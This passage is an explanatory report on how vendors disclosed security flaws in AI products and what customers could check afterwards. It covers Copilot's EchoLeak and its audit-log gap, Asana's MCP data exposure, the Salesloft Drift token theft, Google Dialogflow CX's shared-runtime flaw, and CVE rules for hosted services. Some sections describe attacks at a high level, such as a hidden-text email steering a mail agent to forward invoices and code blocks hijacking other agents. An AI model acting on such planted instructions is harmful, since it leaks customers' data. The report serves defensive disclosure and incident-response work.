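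Customers still knew that the flaw had existed and could ask Microsoft about it. They could also check whether they had barred Copilot from reading outside emails, an option Aim Labs noted, and use Aim's published research as a rough guide to what a malicious email might look like. Customers with incomplete audit logs could do none of this unless they happened to read Korman's post, the press coverage or an entry such as the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*.

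Microsoft disclosed the flaw that it said had harmed nobody, but did not disclose the one that had probably left gaps in many customers' audit records. The severity ratings explain this, but customers had more to do about the undisclosed one.

While EchoLeak was exploitable, from at least January to May 2025, Copilot's audit log could omit items that Copilot had opened. A customer who read the EchoLeak record in June and searched the log for suspicious outside emails was relying on a log that Microsoft did not fully repair until August. Gruss told Goldman that the EchoLeak attack also made Copilot hide the source of its instructions from the user. It is unclear whether this could also keep the malicious email out of the audit log, and a customer who did not know about the logging flaw had no reason to consider that possibility.

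## Asana and Salesloft Drift: vendors that told customers directly

In 2025 Asana and Salesloft, which both sell hosted software to businesses, warned customers directly about security failures in their AI features. Asana wrote to every customer that had used the faulty feature, although it had no sign that anyone had seen another company's data. In Salesloft's case, attackers had stolen data, but the company's first warnings left out some of the customers at risk.

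### Asana's bug and the customers who had used the feature

Asana, which makes software for planning and tracking projects, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting AI assistants to other software, and an MCP server answers the assistant's requests. Through Asana's server, a user could ask ChatGPT or Copilot which tasks were overdue, and the assistant would look up the answer in their company's Asana account.

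Asana's MCP server had a bug, apparently from the start, that could show one organisation's data to users in another. The exposed data was limited to what an MCP user had permission to open, but could include task details, comments and uploaded files, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025).

Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. On 16 June it wrote to every customer with at least one user of the server, and it brought the server back the next day. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected. By writing only to customers who had used the feature, Asana could warn everyone at risk while contacting fewer than 1% of its customers.

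Asana said in its notice, much of which the security company UpGuard (2025) quoted, that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the server, and that no hack or malicious activity had caused it. UpGuard reported no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. This resembles possible exploitation, except that the people who might have seen the data were other customers, who need not have done anything wrong. They might not even have noticed, because an assistant could have included another company's task in a summary without making clear where it came from.

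Customers could fill in a form to get logs and metadata about their use of the server, including a list of their own users whose data others might have read. Asana also promised a report on the causes to anyone who asked. Customers had to reconnect to the server themselves, so a company that missed the email would still notice that its assistant no longer worked with Asana.

Asana asked customers to review what they had recently retrieved through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization". This instruction was less well judged, because deletion protects the company whose data leaked but also destroys evidence of the leak. If a customer found another company's price list in an AI summary and deleted it, Asana might never learn about it and could not tell the owner. TechRadar advised users to report such finds to Asana, and it would be best to do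 that before deleting anything.

### The twelve days before the notice

Asana probably knew whom to warn well before 16 June. On 5 June, it wrote on its status page, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), that the server was unavailable to customers who had opted in. But it called the outage "maintenance" and did not mention a bug until 16 June.

Asana had reasons to wait. No more data could leak while the server was offline, and Asana may have used the time to work out which users the bug had affected and prepare the logs. Without that work, it could not have answered questions from 1,000 worried companies.

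But customers may have lost evidence in the meantime. On 5 June, a company that keeps its employees' conversations with AI assistants for 30 days could have searched back to 6 May, which covers almost the whole exposure window. By 16 June, it could search back only to 17 May. Any password in its Asana tasks would also have stayed in use for another twelve days. Someone who reads that a server is down for maintenance has no reason to save old conversations or change passwords.

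Asana could have sent a short message on 5 June saying that data might have crossed between organisations and asking customers to keep their conversations, then sent the details on 16 June. The early warning could not have helped attackers, because the server was offline. UpGuard called Asana's transparency commendable, which was mostly true of the notice but not of the status page.

### How attackers used Drift's access tokens

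Salesloft sells software for sales teams. In 2024 it bought Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and turn them into sales leads. Drift connects to the customer's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. When a customer authorises a connection, Drift stores an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it, including a thief, into the other system without a password.

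Between March and June 2025, attackers accessed the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code, according to findings by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, published in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They then broke into Drift's systems and took customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's public advisory, reported that the attackers then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys that would open other systems.

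CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Surviving records of the attackers' queries confirmed exploitation at many of these organisations.

### A warning for Salesforce users only

Salesloft published its first alert on 20 August, although CyberScoop dates it to the 19th. The company said it had detected a security issue in Drift that day and had cut Drift's connections to Salesforce "out of an abundance of caution". It asked administrators to reconnect, which takes a few minutes. As Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, Salesloft did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. An administrator who followed the instructions would have had no reason to check old support tickets for passwords, which the attackers might already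 have copied.

The alert also said that the issue did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft repeated this around 25 August, when it gave the dates of the theft and said, "All impacted customers have been notified." Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, told readers that the impact appeared to be limited to companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's advisory of 26 August also repeated the claim, attributing it to Salesloft.

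But the claim was wrong. Drift could connect to 58 third-party products, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. On 27 August Salesloft confirmed that the incident could affect all of them, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). The next day, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues now told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Lowenstein Sandler then published *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*.

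Elastic, which makes search software, was one of the companies that the early warnings missed. Salesloft had claimed that all affected customers had been notified, but Elastic investigated anyway because it used Drift. Its Salesforce account was untouched, but an outsider may have been able to read one mailbox connected through Drift Email. A few messages in that mailbox contained credentials that might still have worked, and Elastic warned the customers concerned.

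Sophos, a security company, also used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, so it would have been safe according to the first alert. It replaced all its Drift credentials and asked its suppliers whether the attack had affected them. It found that an affected outside system had held limited support data about 20 Sophos customers.

Salesloft told customers who had connected Drift to products other than Salesforce that they were unaffected, when it should have said that it did not know. The mistake is understandable, because the first evidence came from Salesforce, which noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. Salesforce alerted the security companies HackerOne, BeyondTrust and Rubrik on 22 August, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a public list of victims. The absence of reports about the dozens of other products may only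 have meant that nobody had looked. Exploitation of Drift was confirmed, but exploitation through those other connections was still only a possibility.

Its statement that all affected customers had heard also seems to have been wrong about Salesforce users. According to the same list, Pantheon, a website host, learned of the incident on 28 August, about two weeks after attackers took its Salesforce data, though an earlier message may have gone to the wrong person. Elastic was more careful with its own customers, telling those it had not contacted that it had not identified them as affected. That wording allows for the possibility that its search missed a victim.

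When a vendor writes only to customers it has evidence were attacked, how many victims it misses depends on how much its logs cover. In the mail agent case, suppose attackers hit 50 of the 1,000 companies and the vendor could find a fifth of the attacks in its logs. It would warn 10 victims and miss 40. If, like Asana, it wrote to everyone who had used the agent, it would reach all 50, but 950 other companies would have to spend time checking too.

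Broad precautions can disrupt customers' work. Salesforce also cut its connection to Salesloft's main sales platform, where Mandiant later found no sign of attackers beyond limited reconnaissance. Until Salesforce restored the connection, Salesloft's customers could not import Salesforce records or use forecasting tools normally. A broad warning is less disruptive than a broad shutdown because each recipient can decide how much to do.

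A vendor that notifies only its current customers may also miss some victims. CyberScoop reported that Mandiant found one victim that may have been a former Drift customer. A vendor that still holds a former customer's token or data should notify that customer too.

### When customers have to warn their own customers

The theft also affected people who had never used Drift, because they had written to companies that did. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had connected Drift to the Salesforce account where it kept its support tickets. Cloudflare (2025) reported that attackers copied the text of those tickets on 17 August, in just over three minutes.

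Three days later, Salesloft published its first alert on its website, but Cloudflare had no indication that the alert concerned Cloudflare's systems. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August. Cloudflare investigated for ten days, then told its affected customers on 2 September by email and by banners in their online accounts. This was 16 days after the theft, and Cloudflare had not known about the theft for the first six.

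Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into their tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for its own service and replaced them, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. It could not replace a customer's password for another company's product, so it urged customers to change any credentials they had shared in a ticket and told them where to download their old tickets to check.

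Salesloft told PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers to technical faults, about a potential security issue on 20 August. It confirmed the attack on 23 August and recommended further steps on 27 August, according to *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025). On 29 August PagerDuty told its own customers that the incident had exposed no PagerDuty credentials, which was probably too broad a reassurance. By 4 September it had found PagerDuty keys in some of the exposed tickets and revoked them. The earlier statement may have referred only to credentials belonging to PagerDuty's own staff, but a customer who had pasted a key into a ticket could easily have taken it to mean that the key was safe.

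It is unclear how much harm these delays caused. According to CyberScoop, Mandiant's investigations in late August had not found anyone using the stolen credentials. But the attackers were looking for credentials, and each day before a warning gave them more time to use any they found.

### Indicators and instructions

Salesloft and Google published the same 20 internet addresses that the attackers had used. Most belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Both companies also listed user-agent strings, which programs use to identify themselves to a server. A customer could search its logs for the addresses and strings, but a match did not always prove an attack. Google marked two of its four strings as malicious, while the other two belong to ordinary Python tools that a company's own programmers might use. Cloudflare later published the addresses and strings from its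 own investigation so that others could search for them.

Salesloft also told customers to investigate any successful connection that used a Drift token but didn't come from one of the known addresses for Drift's genuine traffic. This test is stronger than checking a list of known attackers' addresses because it can also detect an attacker whose address nobody has published.

The attackers deleted records of their query jobs to hide what they had done, but other logs survived. Larsen and colleagues told customers to ask Salesforce for the exact queries that attackers had run in their accounts. They also advised customers to search their Salesforce data for words such as "password" and for "AKIA", which appears in the identifiers of long-term AWS access keys, and to replace any credentials they found. These instructions were much more useful than the request to reconnect, because they dealt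 with what the attackers might already have taken.

A vendor can also give instructions too early. Some customers had connected other products to Drift with their own keys, and on 27 August Salesloft told them to cancel those keys and enter new ones. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, so new keys entered in late August may also have been at risk. When it took Drift offline, Salesloft told these customers to cancel their keys but did not tell them to enter new ones.

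### What a useful notice contains

Asana and Salesloft could write to customers directly because they knew who used their products, and both had records to share. The vendor of the hypothetical mail agent is in a similar position. The day after its repair, it could send each of the 1,000 companies a message like this:

> Your company used our mail agent between 1 January and 3 June. During that time, a stranger could make the agent forward your invoices by sending you an email with hidden text. We blocked this on the evening of 3 June. We found no sign of such forwarding from your account in our logs, but they go back only to 4 May, so we cannot tell whether it happened before then. Please search your mail since 1 January for the text pattern below, and check whether any invoices went to addresses you do not recognise. If you find anything, please keep the messages and tell us. We have attached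 a list of everything the agent has forwarded for you since 4 May. We will write again by 17 June, even if we have found nothing new.

A customer legally required to report a breach would also need to know what else the agent could have forwarded, such as staff records or medical letters. If the notice included the full text pattern, an attacker who obtained it might adapt the pattern to get around the repair. The vendor could instead supply a few distinctive phrases that let customers search for the attack without revealing all of it.

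Because the vendor promises a second message, it can send the first before it knows the full scope. Salesloft also published its first alert on the day it said it had detected the problem, which gave customers an early chance to act. It could have alerted them just as quickly without misleading Elastic and Sophos if it had said that it did not yet know whether Drift's other connections were safe.

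## Google Dialogflow CX: a fixed flaw that customers' logs did not record

Asana and Salesloft both had records to share with their customers. When Google fixed a flaw in Dialogflow CX in June 2026, customers had much less evidence to examine, because an attacker would have done the damage in software that only Google could inspect. The main account is Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), a post by the security company that found and named the flaw.

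### Code blocks and the runtime they shared

Dialogflow CX is a managed agent platform on which companies build chatbots and voice assistants for uses such as customer support, banking and health care. Developers direct these agents with playbooks, which by Google's definition give the language model a goal and, optionally, a list of steps for reaching it. Developers can also add code blocks, written in Python, where the agent's behaviour should not depend on the model alone. A code block can check what a user typed, call one of the agent's tools or make the agent reply with a fixed sentence.

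Google ran these code blocks on its own servers. Customers group their Google Cloud services into projects, and Varonis found that all the agents with code blocks in one project shared a single runtime. Customers could not inspect or control this runtime.

Google Cloud's documentation page *Code blocks* states that a code block cannot store data or contact outside systems directly. In Varonis' tests, however, code blocks could contact an outside server and change the shared software that ran the code blocks of every agent in the project. A person who could edit one agent could therefore take control of the others.

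That person could read an agent's whole conversation with a user and send a copy elsewhere, or make the agent send any message, such as, in Varonis's example, a request to log in again. Users would have had little reason to distrust that request, since it came from the company's own chatbot. The attack did not mislead the language model, so defences against prompt injection would not have stopped it.

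Varonis also reported two related weaknesses. Code blocks could send data past VPC Service Controls, which customers use to stop data from leaving protected services. The runtime exposed an access token for one of Google's own service accounts, although that account had few privileges.

### What an attacker needed first

Exploiting the flaw required permission to update playbooks on at least one agent with code blocks, so The Hacker News concluded that the realistic threat was a malicious insider or a stolen developer account. The flaw as Varonis described it did not let one Google customer reach another's agents, because agents shared a runtime only within a project.

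Someone with this permission could already do considerable harm to the agent they were allowed to edit, since an ordinary code block can read the conversation and control the agent's replies. The flaw also let them reach agents they had no right to edit, and it helped them hide. After changing the shared software, an attacker could restore the original code block, so the console where developers manage their agents would look normal while the altered software kept running.

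The flaw mattered more when a company let different people edit different agents. If the same three developers edited every agent, it gave them little extra access. Suppose instead that a bank keeps two agents in one project. An outside contractor maintains the one that answers questions about branch opening hours, and only two senior employees may edit the other, which handles disputed card payments. A thief who stole the contractor's account, which the bank would reasonably treat as low risk, could have used the flaw to read the card disputes and ask the bank's customers for their passwords. The Hacker News observed that a permission that appeared to cover only editing content also allowed its holder to run code.

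### From the report to the complete fix

Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. It is unclear what the April fix left open, so customers cannot tell whether most of the danger ended in April or lasted until June.

The start of the exposure is uncertain too. Google announced code blocks on 24 April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*, so the exposure probably did not begin before then. If code blocks had the flaw from the start, it lasted about fourteen months, and Google knew about it for half of that time.

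Google took seven months to fix the flaw, which is long even compared with the five months Microsoft needed for EchoLeak, though separating agents from a shared runtime may be harder than blocking a malicious email. Google had a good reason to keep quiet during that time, because a description of the flaw would have shown any disgruntled developer how to reach a colleague's agents. Varonis published its post on 7 July, once the fix was complete.

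### What customers' logs could show

According to Varonis, the logs that Google Cloud gives its customers recorded neither the change to the shared software nor the code that an attacker would have added. But an attacker first had to update a playbook, and that update could leave a trace. The Hacker News, which called the attack hard but not impossible to catch, was therefore more accurate than SecurityWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Bug Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Conversations*, which called it "completely invisible" because of what the logs missed.

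Varonis told customers to look first in the data-write log, a part of Google Cloud's audit log. Each entry can show which account made a change, when and from which internet address, so a customer can search for accounts that rarely edit playbooks or for edits at odd hours. But a customer has these entries only if it had already switched the log on. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that Data Access logs, which include data-write entries, are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data analysis product, because they can become very large. Switching them on may also cost money. For Dialogflow, the customer has to select data-write logging in the project's audit settings, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging field definitions*.

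Customers who had switched the log on may not have kept it long enough. Google Cloud stores these entries for 30 days by default, although customers can choose any period up to ten years. When Varonis published its post on 7 July, a log with the default setting went back to 7 June. If Google had completed the fix by then, the log contained nothing from the exposure window. If Google completed it on the last day of June, the log covered at most 23 days of a window that may have lasted 432, or about 5%. By the same calculation as for the mail agent, a search that found nothing would lower the estimated probability of an attack only from 5% to about 4.7%.

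Even a log entry from the right period might not have shown whether someone had exploited the flaw, because an attacker using a developer's account would appear as that developer. Varonis also said the logs did not record the exact configuration changes, so a customer might see that someone had updated a playbook but not what they had changed.

Customers could also misread an empty search result. According to Google Cloud, the ordinary role for viewing logs does not cover Data Access logs in their default location, so an administrator needs a second role to see them. An administrator without that role would find no playbook updates even if the log contained them.

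Google keeps much better records of changes to access rights. It always logs these changes, customers cannot turn the logging off, and the entries last 400 days. On 7 July 2026 they reached back to 2 June 2025, which covers nearly the whole exposure window. They would help a customer if the attacker had first obtained editing rights by changing someone's permissions, but not if the attacker had stolen the account of a developer who already had those rights. A customer with default settings could find out who had gained access to its agents over the past year, but its audit log would not show what they had done with that access. Not logging edits by default may be a sensible saving if an edit can only change a chatbot's wording, but not if it can run code in a runtime that several agents share.

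### Traces outside the audit log

Dialogflow's change history might be more useful than any check Varonis recommended. According to Google Cloud's *Change history*, Dialogflow records every change to an agent, and customers can compare the versions before and after a change. Each entry includes the user's email address, the action, the part of the agent it affected and the time, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. If the history covers code blocks, it could show that malicious code was added and later removed, even though the console now looks normal. Google's documentation does not mention code blocks or give a retention period, so customers would have to check whether their own history includes code blocks and how far back it goes.

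Dialogflow also periodically backs up agents that have changed, according to Google Cloud's *Agent backup*. A backup might have captured a malicious code block if it ran before the attacker removed the code. But users can delete backups, and the backups would probably have missed malicious code that an attacker replaced with the original within minutes.

To check what an agent told its users, a company could quickly search stored conversations for replies containing the word "password". This could expose an attacker who sent false messages, but not one who only read the conversations. The company has these records only if logging was turned on for that agent and the retention period it chose has not passed, according to Google Cloud's *Conversation history*.

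Varonis suggested two more checks. Customers can search failed requests for error messages, which malicious code sometimes leaves there, and they can review the code blocks now in their agents. Varonis acknowledged that the second check would catch only a "sloppy attacker".

Suppose a thief used the contractor's account to change one of the bank's code blocks in January 2026 and restored the original the next day. In July, the bank has either no data-write log or one that begins in June, and its current code blocks look normal. If the change history covers code blocks and goes back six months, it may show two edits a day apart that the contractor does not remember making. That would be a strong lead, but Varonis' list of checks does not include the change history, so the bank would have to think of looking there.

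### "No customer action is required"

A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that Google had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue and had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). The statement ended, "No customer action is required."

Varonis gave different advice, writing that "Varonis and Google recommend" that customers check their configurations for suspicious playbook updates and analyse past ones. It also told customers how to make sure the flaw had not affected them.

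The two statements are compatible if "action" means installing an update or changing a setting, which seems to be how Google uses the word. In December 2025, Google Cloud announced that it had fixed a flaw in Dialogflow's website chat window that let people bypass a login, and added, "No user action is required." On this reading, Google told customers that they were now safe without doing anything, while Varonis recommended an optional check for past exploitation.

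But few customers would read Google's statement so narrowly. The sentence about action came directly after the one about compromise, so a busy security manager would naturally conclude that they didn't need to look for past attacks. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) repeated Google's assurance but also suggested that companies with sensitive chatbots might want to look for unauthorised playbook changes from before June.

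Varonis is also the only source for Google's recommendation. Google may have approved the wording before publication, or Varonis may have summarised a private exchange too loosely. If Google did support the advice, it could have said so in its statement to Axios, which many customers would have seen before a security company's technical post.

Google had some reason not to ask every customer to investigate. Few of them would have had useful logs, the likely attacker was someone with access to the customer's own accounts, and that person would also have had to discover a flaw that Google itself had missed. Most searches would have found nothing. Still, Google could have avoided the contradiction with two sentences:

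Customers do not need to install anything. Those who used code blocks before the fix in June can check their agents' change history for edits they do not recognise.

Varonis and Google both said they knew of no exploitation, but their statements don't show how thoroughly anyone had looked. Varonis had worked only in its own Google Cloud environment and could not see other customers' agents, so its statement is weak evidence. Google's could be much stronger, because Google ran the shared software and any altered copy still in use when it applied the fix would have been on its servers. Google may also have had records of the runtime's connections to outside servers. But it did not tell Axios which records it had searched or how far back they went, details that AWS gave in its AppSync bulletin. If Google had checked every runtime since April 2025 for altered software, saying so would have reassured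 customers more than anything in their own logs. Without that statement, customers who used code blocks have to treat exploitation as possible, though probably unlikely.

### Whether Google wrote to customers

It is not publicly known whether Google notified customers directly. eWeek found no separate Google advisory in the sources it checked on 7 July. At the end of August, the newest entry in Google Cloud's *Dialogflow* release-notes feed was from 7 May and concerned a different flaw.

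Google also contacts Dialogflow customers by email, so it may have told them about Rogue Agent that way. A June 2025 release note, for example, refers to "notification emails to customers" about access tokens that Google was withdrawing. An email about Rogue Agent would have gone only to the customers concerned and might never have become public, so the available evidence does not show that Google fixed the flaw silently.

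Asana messaged only the customers who had used its faulty feature. If Google did not notify its customers, it could have done the same for those who had used playbooks with code blocks. Such a message would probably have been voluntary, because Google's contract requires it to report a "data incident", meaning an actual breach of its security rather than just a flaw that someone could have exploited.

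### The Dialogflow flaw that received a CVE record

Google published more about another Dialogflow CX flaw that it fixed the same spring. A user with certain roles could import a specially made playbook, gain extra privileges and possibly take over the whole Google Cloud project, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026). The record is a no-action CVE, which means the flaw was in a hosted service, the vendor has already fixed it, and customers need to take no action.

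| | Rogue Agent | CVE-2026-4764 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | Permission to update playbooks on one agent | An account with certain roles |
| Possible reach | All agents with code blocks in the project | The whole project |
| Complete fix | June 2026 | 15 March 2026 |
| First known public description | Varonis' post, 7 July 2026 | Google's release notes, 7 May 2026 |
| CVE record | None | Published 11 June 2026 |
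| Severity | Critical, according to Varonis | 9.4 out of 10 (critical), according to Google |
| Advice on finding past attacks | Review playbook updates, failed requests and code blocks | None in the CVE record or release notes |

Both flaws required an account with some rights in the customer's project, and both let the attacker use a playbook to gain rights that the customer had never granted. The import flaw could do more damage, because a project may contain databases and other services besides its agents. This may be why only that flaw received a CVE record. Google's general policy is to issue CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services, and it may have rated Rogue Agent lower than Varonis did. The Hacker News reported that Google had assigned no CVE to Rogue Agent, but gave no reason. Customers, like Korman with the Copilot logging flaw, could not tell whether the vendor had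 followed its own rules unless they knew its severity rating.

The CVE record helped spread news of the import flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed the flaw the same day in *CVE-2026-4764* (2026). GCVE's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, which entered "none" under exploitation, as it had for EchoLeak. A company that follows any of these catalogues could have learned about the flaw without reading Google's release notes. Rogue Agent had no CVE record, so companies had to come across Varonis' post or the press coverage to learn about it.

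The record was of little use, however, to a customer who wanted to know about past attacks. Lutra Security's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import* (2026), another copy of the record, lists the product as affected up to 15 March but gives neither the date the flaw first appeared nor an indicator to search for. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.4 but its urgency "clear", the lowest level in the scoring system, presumably because customers had nothing to install. A customer who sorts warnings by urgency might not have read it.

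The delay also reduced what customers could find. Google requested the CVE number by 24 March, nine days after the fix, but did not describe the flaw in its release notes until 7 May or publish the CVE record until 11 June. If Google logs playbook imports the same way as playbook updates, a customer who had switched on the data-write log and kept its default retention on 7 May could see entries only as far back as 7 April. By then, all entries from before the fix would have expired. In the Rogue Agent case, customers at least received a list of checks, but it came from Varonis, after most of the default logs had expired.

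Google could have sent a short notice on the day it fixed the import flaw, asking customers to save their logs. Customers with default settings would have had until mid-April to export the last entries from before the fix.

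## CVE records for hosted services and for agent tools

Google published a CVE record for one fixed flaw in Dialogflow CX but not for Rogue Agent, and Microsoft declined to publish one for the gaps in Copilot's audit log. Vendors can make these choices because the CVE Program's rules recommend far more than they require. Even a vendor that follows every recommendation does not have to write to its customers or search for past attacks.

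### How a flaw gets a CVE record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known flaw one identifier, so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the program, and CISA is its only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By October 2024, the catalogue held more than 240,000 identifiers, and over 400 organisations could assign them, according to Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* (2024).

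These organisations are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Each covers a range of products or flaws, called its scope, and many vendors are CNAs for their own products. If the vendor of the hypothetical mail agent is a CNA, it first decides after the researcher's report whether the agent has a vulnerability. The CVE program's definition includes weaknesses that someone can exploit to do harm and behaviour that allows a breach of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

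If the vendor decides to assign a CVE number, it reserves one and writes the record. The record has to name an affected product, describe the flaw and its type, and link to at least one public page about it. The vendor has 72 hours to publish the record after making the number public. Other databases then copy the record, and customers' scanning tools can check for installed copies of the affected version.

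The last step works only for installed software. A customer of the mail agent has no copy to scan and usually cannot see which version the vendor is running.

### Why older rules left out hosted software

For years the CVE program excluded most flaws in cloud services. Seifried and Chin (2018), in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*, explained that a flaw generally had to meet five criteria to get an identifier, one of which, INC3, admitted only software that customers controlled or could install. A flaw in a customer database therefore qualified only if the database was on the company's own server rather than the vendor's.

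INC3 made sense when companies ran most of their own software and used CVE records mainly to find out what to update. But as companies moved to cloud services, they lost track of more and more flaws. Seifried and Chin pointed out that vendors and databases normally attached workarounds and technical references to a CVE identifier, so a flaw without one was hard to track.

The CVE program later allowed identifiers for cloud flaws, but for a time only the provider could assign or request one, according to Art, a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list. Providers could therefore block CVE records of their own flaws.

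The CVE Program began rewriting its rules in mid-2022, and the new version came into force on 8 August 2024. CVE Program (2024) told CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that cloud and AI products were no longer automatically excluded, and that another CNA could now assign an identifier if the vendor declined. It also advised them to lean towards assigning one for a sufficiently harmful flaw that might become public, even if customers did not need to act, but said that the CNA "still gets to decide what 'significant harm' means".

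Some people missed the change. Someone complained that two flaws from 2025 no longer qualified for CVE records, apparently because they were in a cloud service. Art replied that the records could have stayed, with a tag identifying the product as a hosted service.

### What Microsoft and Google promised

In June 2024, before the new rules took effect, Microsoft announced that it would publish CVE records for critical cloud flaws. Google Cloud adopted the same policy later that year. Amazon Web Services also issues CVE identifiers for its cloud products, according to Kovacs.

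Microsoft justified its policy by citing the new rules, under which a CNA should publish a record for a flaw if it could cause significant harm "or" if other parties have to act or assess the risk. Microsoft called the "or" significant because it meant that a serious flaw deserved a record even when customers did not need to act.

Because of the same "or", a less serious flaw should also get a CVE record if customers have to assess the risk. Under its policy, Microsoft doesn't issue records for such flaws if it rates them below critical, as it rated the Copilot logging flaw. Korman's objection to that threshold closely matched the wording of the rule that Microsoft had quoted.

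Microsoft also acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on flaws that needed no action. It added a column to its online list of flaws, and a marker to its data feed, so that customers could filter these records out. Microsoft said it would also tag the CVE record itself "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that customers had nothing to do. Google said the same about the tag.

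Under the CVE Program's rules, however, the tag means only that every known affected product is a fully hosted service. Microsoft and Google treat it as also meaning that customers need not check their logs, which encourages customers to ignore CVE records that may concern past access to their data.

Google published a record of this kind in July 2026 for a critical flaw in three of its data tools. The flaw could have let an attacker take over another customer's repository, where companies keep files such as code. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) states that "No customer action is required" because Google had already protected the affected products. A company that kept valuable code there might still want to check whether anyone had changed it.

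### What the current rules require

The current version is the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), numbered 4.2.0 and in force since 25 August 2026. In these rules, "must" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. These are the ones that matter most for a fixed flaw in a hosted agent:

| Rule | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.1 | Must | The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Others may do so if it declines. |
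| 4.2.2.2 | Should | A CNA publishes a flaw and assigns an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA or supplier has to act or assess the risk. |
| 4.2.3 | Must not | A CNA bases its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. |
| 4.2.5 | Must not | A CNA assigns an identifier to a flaw it does not intend to publish, unless the flaw is already public or likely to become so. |
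| 4.4.3 | Should | A CNA assigns an identifier if it has tried in good faith and cannot reach a clear decision. |
| 5.1.11.1 | Must | A CNA adds the hosted-service tag if all known affected products are fully hosted. |

The mail agent's vendor could follow every "must" in this table and never tell anyone about the flaw. If it fixes the agent in June and decides to publish nothing, Rule 4.2.5 forbids it to assign an identifier. It cannot give "this is only a cloud service" as its sole reason, but it can say that it judged the harm insignificant. Its silence would go against only the recommendation in 4.2.2.2, which clearly applies because 1,000 companies have to assess whether someone stole their invoices.

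The penalties are also mild. The organisation that oversees a CNA must review serious or repeated failures to follow the rules, and the program's board may withdraw the CNA's status. A vendor that loses this status can no longer assign identifiers, but it can keep selling its product. And it would be hard to show a serious failure if the vendor had only disregarded a recommendation.

There are good reasons for this leniency. Participation is voluntary, and vendors might leave a program that forced them to publish every flaw. A large cloud provider presumably also fixes many small flaws that could never have harmed anyone, and a record for each would make the important ones harder to find. But these reasons apply mainly to trivial flaws. The program could make 4.2.2.2 mandatory for flaws that might have exposed customers' data and let vendors choose whether to disclose the rest.

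### When the vendor declines

Under rule 4.2.1, an outsider can sometimes get a record that the vendor does not want. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier, or does not answer within 72 hours, the overseeing organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides yes, it must direct another CNA, normally a CNA of last resort, to assign an identifier.

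When a vendor declines to assign a CVE identifier to a flaw that is not yet public, the researcher's next step depends on the vendor's reason. If the vendor agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an identifier, the researcher can turn to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of last resort. If the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure.

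Anyone could have requested a CVE record for Rogue Agent once Varonis made it public on 7 July 2026, and for the Copilot logging flaw once Korman posted about it. A record written by an outsider would probably have lacked detail, though, because only the vendor knows when the flaw began, when the fix was complete and what its own logs contain.

Under the August 2026 version, a CNA must now also offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict what is needed to assign it and publish the record. A vendor that accepts reports only through a bug bounty with a strict secrecy clause gives up its right to decide first.

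None of this helps when the vendor found the flaw itself, because no outsider knows to ask for a CVE record. OpenAI (2025), which is a CNA for its own products, assigns identifiers for flaws that external parties report, and its policy covers flaws discovered outside its "standard internal security processes". Rule 4.2.2.2 makes no such distinction, and customers have no reason to make one either. If strangers could read a company's data for five months, the company's risk was the same whoever found the flaw.

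### Whether a missed prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

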